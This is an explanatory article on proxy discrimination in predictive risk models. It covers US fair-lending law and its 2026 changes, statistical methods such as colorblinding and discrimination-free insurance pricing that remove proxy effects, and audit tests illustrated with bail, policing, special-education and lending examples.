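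The same reasoning resolves much of the apparent conflict with the lending audit. The platform's blind model underestimated risk for Black borrowers, but it still rated them as riskier than white borrowers on average. Among applicants who would have repaid, it may therefore have rejected Black applicants more often than white applicants. A blind model can favor a group relative to others with the same predicted risk while disfavoring it relative to others with the same outcomes.

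### Why US credit law creates a bind

Two federal laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all types of credit. ECOA at first prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status, but in 1976 Congress added other characteristics, including race, religion, national origin and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out ECOA's detailed requirements in Regulation B.

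These laws forbid disparate treatment, so a lender cannot put race or sex into its model, even to make the predictions more accurate. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as a variable, as long as age does not count against older applicants, but no other protected characteristic.

Courts and regulators have also applied a second standard, disparate impact, to practices that are neutral on their face. A borrower must first identify a practice that produces a significant gap between groups. The lender can then defend it by showing a legitimate need. Under the old text of Regulation B, the practice could still be illegal if the lender could reasonably meet that need in a less unequal way. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* notes that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan terms. A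 lender can't defend higher prices for one group by arguing that its members are willing to pay more.

The disparate impact and disparate treatment standards can conflict. The audited platform charged women more than their risk justified, which the researchers say could have counted as disparate impact. The most direct correction is to add sex to the model, but that is disparate treatment. A lender could look for new inputs that explain why women default less often, but nobody knows what those inputs are or whether lenders could collect them.

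Lenders and regulators usually look for disparate impact by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. This ratio and the profit test can give opposite results. If a group has a higher average risk, a lender using a model may approve fewer of the group's members and still undercharge those it approves.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed changing Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, without changing its position, effective July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

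Regulation B now states that ECOA does not include an "effects test", the rule's name for disparate impact. Neutral criteria are illegal only if they serve as proxies that a lender designed or applied with intent to help or harm a protected group.

This definition of a proxy is much narrower than the statistical one. Under the new rule, a lender would violate ECOA if it chose zip codes to avoid Black borrowers, but not if it used them because they predict default, even if much of their predictive power came from race. The rule reduces the legal risk of using a blind model with systematic errors, but it keeps the ban on aware models, so lenders gain no new way to correct those errors.

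The new rule also closes one of the few legal routes by which lenders could consider race or sex. ECOA allows *special purpose credit programs*, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders could previously limit some of these programs to members of a particular group, but the new rule bars them from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

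In its legal argument, the CFPB points out that the Fair Housing Act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects, while ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the housing law's wording when it held in 2015 that the law covers disparate impact. Opponents reply that the same decision applied disparate impact to a section on real-estate loans that has no such wording. They also cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee said it expected courts and agencies to consider the effects of lenders' practices.

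The CFPB answers that the section on real-estate loans appears alongside other provisions that imply disparate impact, whereas ECOA has no such provisions. The argument is serious, but it contradicts almost 50 years of the government's own interpretation, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The agency acknowledges that courts have the final say on what the law means. It is unclear whether they will agree with the new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

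The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in August, announcing that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind, though it would still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that fear of such claims pushes businesses to balance their results by race. It also lists BISG among "dodgy statistical methodologies", citing high error rates for racial minorities.

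The hostility to BISG could make blind models harder to check, since lenders can't ask most applicants about their race. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate race to test their own compliance. The agency declined to add such guidance, saying it would be too detailed for a regulation, but did not prohibit the practice.

### What lenders still have to follow

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because unequal results can still create liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Mortgage lenders therefore still face a federal disparate-impact standard. The Act generally doesn't cover online lenders that make ordinary personal loans, like the one in the audit, so state law now matters more for these lenders.

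Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government, and lenders are resisting. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. The lending audit describes the same conflict, although a lender can sometimes reduce a gap by changing or dropping an input without using anyone's race in the decision.

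The federal rule also faces challenges in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in May 2026 (WRE News, *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). They asked a federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes, including the removal of disparate impact and the new limits on special purpose credit programs.

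## Can proxy effects be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can completely remove a proxy effect from a linear model. The other inputs then keep the weights they have in the aware model, but the predictions are less accurate than those of an ordinary blind model.

### Deleting every correlated input

The most literal way to remove proxy effects is to delete the sensitive attribute and everything correlated with it. The US Parole Commission did this only in part with its Salient Factor Score, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Yang and Dobbie report that early versions used employment, education and family characteristics. The commission dropped these because they were heavily correlated with race, but it kept prior convictions.

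A developer who excluded every input correlated with race would have almost none left. Yang and Dobbie checked 11 inputs in New York court records, including age, past convictions, type of charge and average income in the county, and all of them were correlated with race. Some correlations were tiny. For example, 10% of white defendants and 9% of Black defendants faced a property charge. In practice, developers would have to decide how much correlation to allow, and allowing any could leave some proxy effect in place.

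Deletion also throws away information that has nothing to do with race. In the example of 100 defendants, a prior record is the only ordinary input. Without it, the model predicts a 50% risk for everyone, which is 30 points too low for Black defendants and 30 points too high for white defendants. It also can't distinguish people with a record from people without one in the same group, although their risks differ widely.

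Another drawback of deleting only some of the correlated inputs is that the remaining ones then carry part of the deleted inputs' predictive information, as the omitted-variable formula shows. Dropping zip code, for instance, may raise the weight on income.

### Training with the attribute and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed keeping the correlated inputs and correcting their weights. Their method has two steps:

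1. Train an aware model. Because the attribute has its own weight, b2, the weights on the other inputs contain none of the direct effect.
2. To make predictions, replace each person's value of the attribute with the population average, Ā.

The prediction is then

b0 + b1·X + b2·Ā

The last term is the same for everyone, so two people with the same inputs always get the same prediction. Developers need to know people's groups to train the model, but its users don't need to know them to make predictions. Using the average, rather than another fixed value, keeps the predictions correct on average across the population.

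Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US program for unemployed workers. A 1993 law requires states to score people who claim unemployment insurance by how likely they are to use up their benefits, and to refer those with high scores to services that help them find work (Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007)). States restrict the inputs to these scores. The New Jersey Administrative Code, for example, requires "nondiscriminatory variables", such as industry or occupation, and bars certain characteristics.

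In this test, the method eliminated proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning contentious inputs. The ordinary blind model fits the training data at least as well as any other linear model that predicts without the attribute, including the corrected model and a model with fewer inputs. But algebra alone does not determine whether the corrected model is more accurate than the one with fewer inputs, so researchers have to compare them on real data.

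### The defendants after the correction

Yang and Dobbie call this method *colorblinding inputs*. In their example, half the defendants are Black, so the constant becomes 0.038 + 0.330 × 0.5 = 0.203, and a prior record adds 0.541. The model predicts a risk of 20% for anyone without a record and 74% for anyone with one, compared with 11% and 82% in the ordinary blind model.

These are the same predictions as the race-neutral benchmark's from earlier. They average 0.64 for Black defendants and 0.37 for white defendants, compared with 0.68 and 0.32 for the blind model and true rates of 0.80 and 0.20. Colorblinding therefore narrows the gap in predictions from 35 points to 27, but increases the average error for each group from about 12 points to 16.5.

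Colorblinding also spreads the error evenly. Compared with the aware model, it scores every Black defendant 16.5 points too low and every white defendant 16.5 points too high. The blind model's errors range from 7 to 26 points, depending on whether a person has a record. Colorblinding preserves the aware model's comparisons within each group and distorts only those between groups.

With only one input, both models rank the defendants in the same order, so a court that detained the 55 people with the highest scores would detain the same people with either model. The correction can change the ranking when there are several inputs, as in the earlier example where a record came to count for more than a serious charge.

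### Where the error goes

The earlier split of the direct effect extends to colorblinding, which returns none of it as a gap in predictions:

| Model | Gap in average predictions | Gap in average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | b1·(gap in X) + b2 | 0 |
| Blind | b1·(gap in X) + b2·R² | b2·(1 − R²) |
| Colorblinding | b1·(gap in X) | b2 |

Colorblinding removes b2·R² from the gap in predictions and adds the same amount to the gap in errors. No method of this kind can avoid this tradeoff, because the proxy effect is the part of the direct effect that the blind model captures.

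If a share p of people belong to the group, the correction raises the average squared error above the blind model's by

b2²·p·(1 − p)·R²

For the defendants, this lowers the share of variation explained from 49% to 47%. The reduction depends on the square of the direct effect, so it is very small when the direct effect is small.

This helps explain why the correction would add so few missed court dates in New York, where the direct effect of race was only 3.5 percentage points. If judges released half of all defendants, using colorblinded scores instead of blind ones would raise the share of released people who miss court from 8.38% to 8.40%. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this would mean 76 more missed court dates and the release of 3,500 more Black defendants citywide over about five years.

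The benefit of removing proxy effects was modest too. It would raise Black defendants' share of those released from 69.5% with the blind model to 70.4%. Leaving out race had a much larger effect, raising the share from 63.6% with the aware model to 69.5%. Judging by the published weights, proxy effects widened the average gap in predicted risk by only about 0.4 points.

The correction also changes little when the other inputs barely predict the attribute. In the invented diabetes example, where R² was about 0.03, colorblinding would move the blind model's predictions for Asian adults from 3.6 points too low to 3.7 points too low.

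### Training on one group

Yang and Dobbie's second method, *minorities as whites*, trains the model only on white people's records and then applies it to everyone. Race has no weight because it doesn't vary in the training data.

The two methods give the same weights on the inputs if those inputs predict the outcome equally well in both groups. In the example they do not:

| | Black defendants who miss court | White defendants who miss court |
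|---|---|---|
| Record | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| No record | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 35 (0%) |

A record raises the risk by 66.7 points among white defendants and 37.5 points among Black defendants. Colorblinding uses a weighted average of the two, 54.1. The "minorities as whites" method uses 66.7 for everyone, which gives average risks of 20% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants. The average prediction is correct for white defendants but off by 27 points for Black defendants.

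Predicted risk depends heavily on which group the model is trained on. Training on Black defendants instead would give white defendants an average predicted risk of 61%, three times their actual rate. Yang and Dobbie prefer white defendants as the baseline because discriminatory policing is less likely to have distorted their criminal records and rearrests.

That argument is weaker if police arrest Black people more readily, because a record may then be less informative about a Black defendant than about a white one. Using the weight learned from white defendants would penalize Black defendants too heavily for having a record. Training on white records corrects what the model learns about a prior record, but the model would still score Black defendants on records affected by the difference in arrests.

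### Train then mask

Computer scientists arrived at a similar method from a different definition of fairness. In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) say a yes-or-no classifier must give the same score to people with the same non-sensitive inputs, and must not reverse the order in which the best model that uses the sensitive attribute ranks two members of the same group. They treat a reversal as a sign that some input is a proxy for the missing attribute.

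The *train then mask* method trains an aware model, treats everyone as a member of one group, and then adds a constant to every score. It uses the constant that gives the most accurate classifications on a separate set of records. For the defendants, treating everyone as white gives risks of 4% and 58%, and adding 16.5 points gives exactly the colorblinded predictions. In a linear model, the two methods differ only in how they set the constant.

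Ghili and colleagues proved that this is the most accurate method that meets both of their requirements, as long as the aware model's ranking of people by their other inputs is the same for every group. This condition can fail if, for example, a higher value of some input raises risk for women and lowers it for men.

Tests of the method used a linear classifier on three standard data sets. The sensitive attribute was sex in the income data, age in the credit data and race in the reoffending data. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people the model classifies as positive.

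| Data set | Accuracy, blind | Accuracy, train then mask | Gap, blind | Gap, train then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.4% | 82.3% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Good or bad credit | 73% | 74% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Reoffending within two years | 76.5% | 76.6% | 22 points | 20 points |

The drop in accuracy for income matters more than it seems to, because predicting a low income for everyone would already be right 75.6% of the time. The added constant may also explain some of the narrower gap. For income, the corrected model put fewer people overall in the high-income class, and a gap tends to shrink when fewer people get a positive prediction. The credit data cover only 1,000 people, so a one-point difference there could easily be due to chance.

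The method still reversed the order of 6% to 26% of pairs within the same group when used with neural networks, which don't satisfy the condition for the proof. Networks trained without the attribute did somewhat worse, reversing 8% to 33%.

### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Insurers face the same problem when they may not charge by sex or ethnicity. The actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed a "discrimination-free" price in 2022. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in insurance. Their follow-up, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), sets out three prices:

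- The *best-estimate price* is the expected cost of claims given a customer's inputs and group, as in an aware model.
- The *unawareness price* is a weighted average of the best-estimate prices for each group, where the weights are the groups' shares among people with the same inputs. This is the blind model.
- The *discrimination-free price* also averages over the groups, but uses the same weights for every customer, normally the groups' shares of the whole population.

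The discrimination-free price for someone with inputs x is the sum of μ(x, d)·P*(d) over all groups d, where μ(x, d) is the best-estimate price for someone with those inputs in group d and P*(d) is the fixed weight on that group.

In a linear model with one term for the attribute, this gives the same result as colorblinding. It also works for any other model, including one where an input matters more in one group. For the defendants, averaging the two groups' actual rates gives a risk of (87.5 + 66.7)/2 = 77% with a record and (50 + 0)/2 = 25% without one.

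These predictions are too high overall. They add up to about 54 of the 100 defendants missing court, when only 50 do. An insurer with the same problem would collect more than it needs to cover claims, and with other data it could collect too little. The fixed weights do not have to match the population, so counting Black defendants as 39% instead of 50% would bring the predicted total down to 50.

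*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the discrimination-free price as removing the direct and indirect causal effects of the sensitive attribute. This interpretation requires assumptions about what causes insurance claims. Without those assumptions, the price is still easy to calculate, but the correction is statistical rather than causal.

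The table applies the methods to the 100 defendants:

| Method | Average risk, Black | Average risk, white | Gap in predictions | Gap in errors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 80.0% | 20.0% | 60.0 points | 0 | 58% |
| Blind | 67.7% | 32.3% | 35.4 points | 24.6 points | 49% |
| Colorblinding | 63.5% | 36.5% | 27.0 points | 33.0 points | 47% |
| Discrimination-free | 66.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 points | 34.0 points | 46% |
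| Minorities as whites | 53.3% | 20.0% | 33.3 points | 26.7 points | 42% |
| No correlated inputs | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 60.0 points | 0% |

### Gaps that remain

Colorblinding leaves a gap of 27 points between Black and white defendants, because a larger share of Black defendants have a prior record. Critics may object that discrimination, such as heavier policing, produced this gap. Yang and Dobbie sympathize, but say they know of no systematic way to correct inputs that are less accurate for one group, and recommend looking for better ones. They also argue that US law does not require equal average predictions, and that trying to force them could be illegal.

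Ghili and colleagues give another reason not to force equality. They imagine a college that rejects an applicant from group A and admits one from group B with the same test score and activities. Group A has much higher test scores overall, so the college still admits three-quarters of group A's applicants and only half of group B's. Equalizing the admission rates would hurt group A, the group facing discrimination. Train then mask would widen group A's lead in admission rates, because it removes the penalty for belonging to the group and keeps the credit for high scores.

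### Predictions that no longer match reality

These methods give up calibration by group, as Ghili and colleagues acknowledge. Blind models usually lack it too, but their predictions are right on average for people with the same inputs. Colorblinding's predictions may not be. The blind model correctly predicts that 82% of defendants with a record miss court, while colorblinding predicts 74%. A judge who took the 74% literally would underestimate the risk for defendants with a record as a whole, and would also be misled about each race.

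Yang and Dobbie accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness, and in New York the loss was small. Biased records would also strengthen their case, but the bias would have to be very large. For the 100 defendants, colorblinding predicts the true gap better than the blind model only if recording errors account for more than about 29 of the 33 points of direct effect.

Whether the correction makes sense also depends on how the score is used. A correction that keeps people out of jail could deny them help in medicine or the unemployment program. It therefore makes most sense when the law or a moral principle forbids counting the direct effect against people, and least sense when a high score brings a benefit.

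### When the model has the wrong form

The correction is only as accurate as the aware model it is based on. A model with a single term for race treats the other inputs as having the same effect for everyone, which is not true in the New York data. A property charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 1.3 points in the model trained on both races but raised it by 2.6 points in the model trained only on white defendants. Ten more years of age lowered the risk by 2.6 points in the first model and 1.2 points in the second. Two reasonable corrections can therefore produce quite different predicted risks for the same defendant.

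The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that colorblinding fails with machine learning. She used the *lasso*, a form of regression that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race in some random samples of the training data and dropped it in others, and the weight on race varied among the samples where it was kept. If the lasso drops race, the model puts no weight on it, so holding race constant corrects nothing.

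Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can train on data on white people alone, or remove race from each input before training. For the second method, they would predict each input from race and keep only the *residual*, the part that race does not predict. But besides removing proxy effects, this can give defendants with the same input different predictions depending on their race. Among the defendants, 80% of Black people and 30% of white people have a record, so having one counts as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a Black defendant and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a white defendant. With the same weight of 0.541, a linear model would predict a risk of 61% for a Black defendant with a record and 88% for a white defendant with one.

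The two groups' average predictions would be equal, but people with the same record would get different scores because of their race. Users of the model would also need to know each person's race. Yang and Dobbie's main methods avoid both results, so the replacement is a different policy. Developers could instead apply the trained model to people's original inputs, but for flexible models this isn't guaranteed to remove the proxy effect.

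In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) use residuals when the sensitive attribute is unrecorded. They look for clusters of people with similar inputs, estimate the probability that each person belongs to each cluster, and remove the part of every input that these probabilities predict. They report much smaller group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy on standard data sets. The method could help lenders, who usually can't ask about race. However, the clusters might reflect income or age more than race, and a lender couldn't check this without some recorded data on race.

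### Is it legal to use race only in training?

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how governments may treat people differently by race. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to explicit racial classifications, so the government must show a compelling reason for them and use race no more than necessary. A court could find that either method classifies people by race, because colorblinding uses race to set the model's weights and the minorities-as-whites method uses it to choose the training records.

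Yang and Dobbie argue that strict scrutiny should not apply, because the model uses race in training to ensure that any two people who differ only in race get the same score. They also point out that courts have allowed some official uses of race without strict scrutiny, such as police descriptions of suspects and questions on the census. Other scholars they cite defend using race in training but not in prediction as a middle ground, and compare it to the audits that employers and universities already carry out.

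Two other legal scholars, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, however, view the process as explicitly discriminating by group membership in order to protect people from the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reject that description, but the comparison with the census only partly supports their position, because the census collects information, whereas a colorblinded risk score influences who goes to jail, and its weights would be different if developers had not used race.

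New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had illegally treated the successful candidates differently because of race. Yang and Dobbie cite the case as a reason to doubt that courts would allow different risk thresholds for different races. Their own methods are easier to defend because they apply one formula to everyone and don't aim for a particular racial balance. But as of 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody using either method.

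The legal risk has probably grown since then. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The decision did not concern predictive models, but it showed that the Court had become more skeptical of using race, even to help minorities. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much an input may act as a proxy. A cap would let developers keep useful inputs that have some proxy effect, but enforcing it would require test data and an agreed way to measure that effect.

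## How can an auditor tell whether an input is acting as a proxy?

An auditor who suspects that an arrest record or a zip code is standing in for race can retrain the model with race and see whether the input's weight changes. Other tests measure how closely an input tracks the attribute, or compare how people with the same risk fare. These tests measure different things, so they can give different results for the same input. They all require data on the attribute or a good estimate of it.

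### Training with and without the attribute

The simplest test, which follows from the omitted-variable formula, is to train the model on the same data with and without the attribute and compare the weights on the suspect input. For the 100 defendants, adding race lowers the weight on a prior record from 0.707 to 0.541, so almost a quarter of the original weight came from race. If the weight had stayed the same, the auditor would conclude that a prior record predicts missed court dates for other reasons.

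This test detects what Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls *substitution*, in which a model relies on an input because it cannot use the attribute. An input that merely correlates with race can pass the test. For example, the result of genetic screening for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race and predicts sickle-cell anemia. Adding race to a model that already includes the screening result would barely change the result's weight, because race adds almost no predictive information.

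The test works less well with algorithms that spread weight over several inputs. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs that predict the outcome equally well because they always have the same value. *Ridge regression*, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, gives each a weight of 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². If only one is available, it gets a weight of 1. An auditor would therefore find that whichever input they suspected was a proxy for the other. The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, so every split between the two has the same penalty, and the weights can change sharply from one sample to the next. An auditor can determine which input stands in for which only by knowing the subject.

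An input's weight can also change when the attribute is left out, even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a lender's algorithm stops adding inputs once it reaches a target accuracy. It uses sex if that is available, and otherwise reaches the target with a savings measure unrelated to sex. The savings measure looks like a proxy because it gets weight only when sex is missing, but nobody could use it to guess an applicant's sex.

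Even in ordinary regression, the estimate of the attribute's weight is less precise when the other inputs predict the attribute well (a high R²), so the auditor is least certain when proxies are strongest. In logistic regression, weights can also change for reasons unrelated to proxies, as explained earlier.

### Correlation plus influence

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, proposed a definition that does not involve retraining. They look for a part of the model that is both correlated with the attribute and influential on the output. A part, or *component*, can include any fraction of each term in the model:

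P = α1·b1·X1 + α2·b2·X2 + … , with every α between 0 and 1

The *association* between a component P of the model and the sensitive attribute A is their squared correlation. The component's *influence* is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The component is a proxy if both numbers exceed thresholds that the auditor chooses. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

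Allowing combinations matters because inputs can reveal more together than separately, as arrests and age did in the earlier example.

The researchers framed the search for the most influential component as an optimization problem that a computer can solve in less than a second. They tried it on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the police model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using data on 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. Its components whose association with race was 0.05 or more had an influence of less than 0.01, so by this definition it made little use of proxies for race.

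They found much stronger proxies in a model they built to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities. None of the model's 90 inputs measured race directly, but the input most closely tied to a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it. A component combining 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

This definition can give a different answer from retraining. For the 100 defendants, a prior record has an association with race of 0.25, and its influence is 1 because it is the only input. Both values stay the same after colorblinding lowers the record's weight to 0.541. An auditor who used retraining would say that the correction had removed the proxy effect, but one who followed Yeom and colleagues would still report a proxy, and would also flag the sickle-cell test.

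Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt a justified input. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. But someone has to decide whether the input is justified. If police were quicker to record Black people as gang members, exempting gang membership would hide that bias.

Tschantz doubts that any statistical definition can identify which inputs to ban. Almost every interesting input correlates at least weakly with race, and many algorithms use every input a little. The correlation also depends on the population. An input might be strongly related to race in the United States as a whole, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. He concludes that a precise ban on proxies would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. Measures of proxy use are therefore more helpful for deciding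 which inputs to investigate first than for deciding which to ban.

### Why controlling for every input finds nothing

Auditors who can't retrain a model may have only its decisions and inputs. They commonly regress the decisions on race and all the inputs, then check whether race still has any weight. This test cannot detect a proxy effect in a model that doesn't take race as an input.

The blind model's score for each of the 100 defendants is 0.111 + 0.707 × record. A regression of that score on record and race reproduces it exactly, with a weight of 0.707 on record and 0 on race, because record alone determines the score. Race would get a weight of 0 even if all of the record's weight in the blind model had come from race.

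An auditor who uses the wrong formula may instead find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a blind model predicts a 20% risk for the earlier blue and red borrowers if their incomes are low or high, and 10% if their incomes are in the middle. A linear regression of the predictions on income and group cannot fit this pattern. It would put a weight of 4 percentage points on being blue because more blue borrowers have extreme incomes.

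Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, showed that a regression can correctly find no direct effect of race and still miss a disparity that risk doesn't explain. They created 10 million artificial police stops, modeled on real ones in New York, in which the decision to frisk someone (pat down their outer clothing for weapons) did not depend on race once the other recorded facts were known. A regression that adjusted for all those facts found similar frisk rates for every race. But among pedestrians equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, as for white pedestrians. The frisk decisions were based on facts that were poorly related to the chance that someone had a weapon.

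### Included-variable bias

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error *included-variable bias*. Controlling for a factor that does not justify a decision can hide the disparity that factor causes. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court considered a power company's requirement of a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

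Suppose a company has 100 white and 100 Black workers who are equally good at their jobs. Sixty of the white workers and 20 of the Black workers have diplomas, and the company promotes everyone with a diploma and nobody else. The promotion rates differ by 40 percentage points. If an auditor controls for diplomas, the difference disappears, which hides the effect of the diploma requirement that the auditor should be questioning.

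Leaving out controls has the opposite risk. If one group were better at the job, an auditor who compared the groups without controls would blame the employer for a difference in skill. The auditor needs to control for skill, and for a diploma only as far as it predicts skill. Ayres suggested including doubtful inputs and capping their weights at a justifiable level, but that level is hard to choose in practice.

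### Comparing people with the same risk

Jung and colleagues let the data set those weights. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk.
2. Regress the decision on race and estimated risk, leaving out the individual inputs.
3. Check how far the result could change if decision-makers knew something about risk that the data do not record.

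Step 1 should include race because an estimate of risk made without it could be wrong for a whole group, which would distort the comparison in step 2. An input such as a diploma affects the comparison only through its contribution to estimated risk, so an input that doesn't help predict risk has almost no effect.

The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. To estimate the risk that a person was carrying a weapon, they trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, where they knew whether the officer had found one. They then used the model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011.

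| What the comparison controls for | Odds of a frisk, Black compared with white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| All recorded facts | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Risk of having a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Most of the disparity disappeared after controlling for every recorded fact, including "furtive movements", which correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. Controlling for risk made the disparity larger than the raw disparity, because the white people police stopped were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

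The risk estimates come from people whom officers chose to frisk. If officers noticed something suspicious but did not write it down, the model would overestimate the risk of people they did not frisk. For step 3, the researchers imagined a hidden fact that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than equally risky white people. This allowance seems generous, because it easily covered the true disparities when the researchers deleted 20 recorded reasons for stops from their artificial data. A later version of the work, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, replaces the hidden fact with a single number, the average gap between true and estimated risk.

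The method gives one average for each pair of groups, which can hide differences within them. Low-risk Hispanic people were more likely to be frisked than low-risk Black people, but the order reversed among high-risk people. The method also requires agreement on the purpose of the decision. If frisks in some neighborhoods had another legitimate purpose, a comparison based only on weapons would be incomplete, so the researchers also controlled for location.

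Risk adjustment and retraining can seem to give opposite results for a blind model. Retraining in effect compares the model with the race-neutral benchmark, while risk adjustment compares it with actual risk, as the profit test did in the lending audit.

### When nobody can observe the right outcome

When police frisk someone, they find out whether that person has a weapon. Many selection processes have no such outcome, so researchers have to control for something that only partly measures what should matter. *The Correlated Proxy Problem* (Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish, 2025) studies this in US special education. In that paper, "proxy" means a stand-in for disability, which causes difficulty because it also carries information about race.

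Black students are more likely than white students to receive special education. Several studies have nonetheless concluded that schools give them too little of it, because they are less likely to receive it than white students with the same test scores. But federal rules say that low scores caused by poor teaching or economic disadvantage do not count as a learning disability. Controlling for scores treats those low scores as if they reflected disability.

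The researchers used a national survey that followed 1,007 Black and 5,479 white students from kindergarten to fifth grade. Without controls, Black students were 3 percentage points more likely than white students to receive special education, though the difference was not statistically significant. After controlling for kindergarten test scores, they were 9 points *less* likely to receive it. When the researchers controlled for family background instead, Black students were 1 point more likely to receive it.

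The correct figure depends on how much of the racial gap in scores comes from disability. In these data, Black students scored 0.47 units lower on a standardized scale, and each unit lowered the chance of special education by 28 points. If g is the part of the score gap unrelated to disability, the corrected difference is

−9 + 28 × g

If disability explained the whole score gap, g would be 0 and the estimate of −9 would be right. If it explained a quarter, g would be about 0.35 and the difference would be roughly +1. If it explained none, the difference would be about +4.

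Souto-Maior and colleagues argue that even a quarter is implausibly high. It would require students with disabilities to score 1.17 standard deviations below other students, almost twice the 0.62 found in earlier research, or a gap of 28 percentage points between Black and white disability rates. The calculation casts serious doubt on the claim that schools underserve Black students, but it doesn't establish the opposite, because it assumes that the model omits nothing else relevant and the small sample makes even the raw difference uncertain.

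### Guessing race from names and addresses

All these tests assume that the auditor knows people's race. US lenders mostly do not, so they and their regulators often use BISG. The method starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then updates it using the person's address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

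P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all races, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the area figure for the same group gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or 73%. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. If the person's first name were twice as common among white people as among Black people, the probability would fall to 1.6/(1.6 + 1.2), or 57%.

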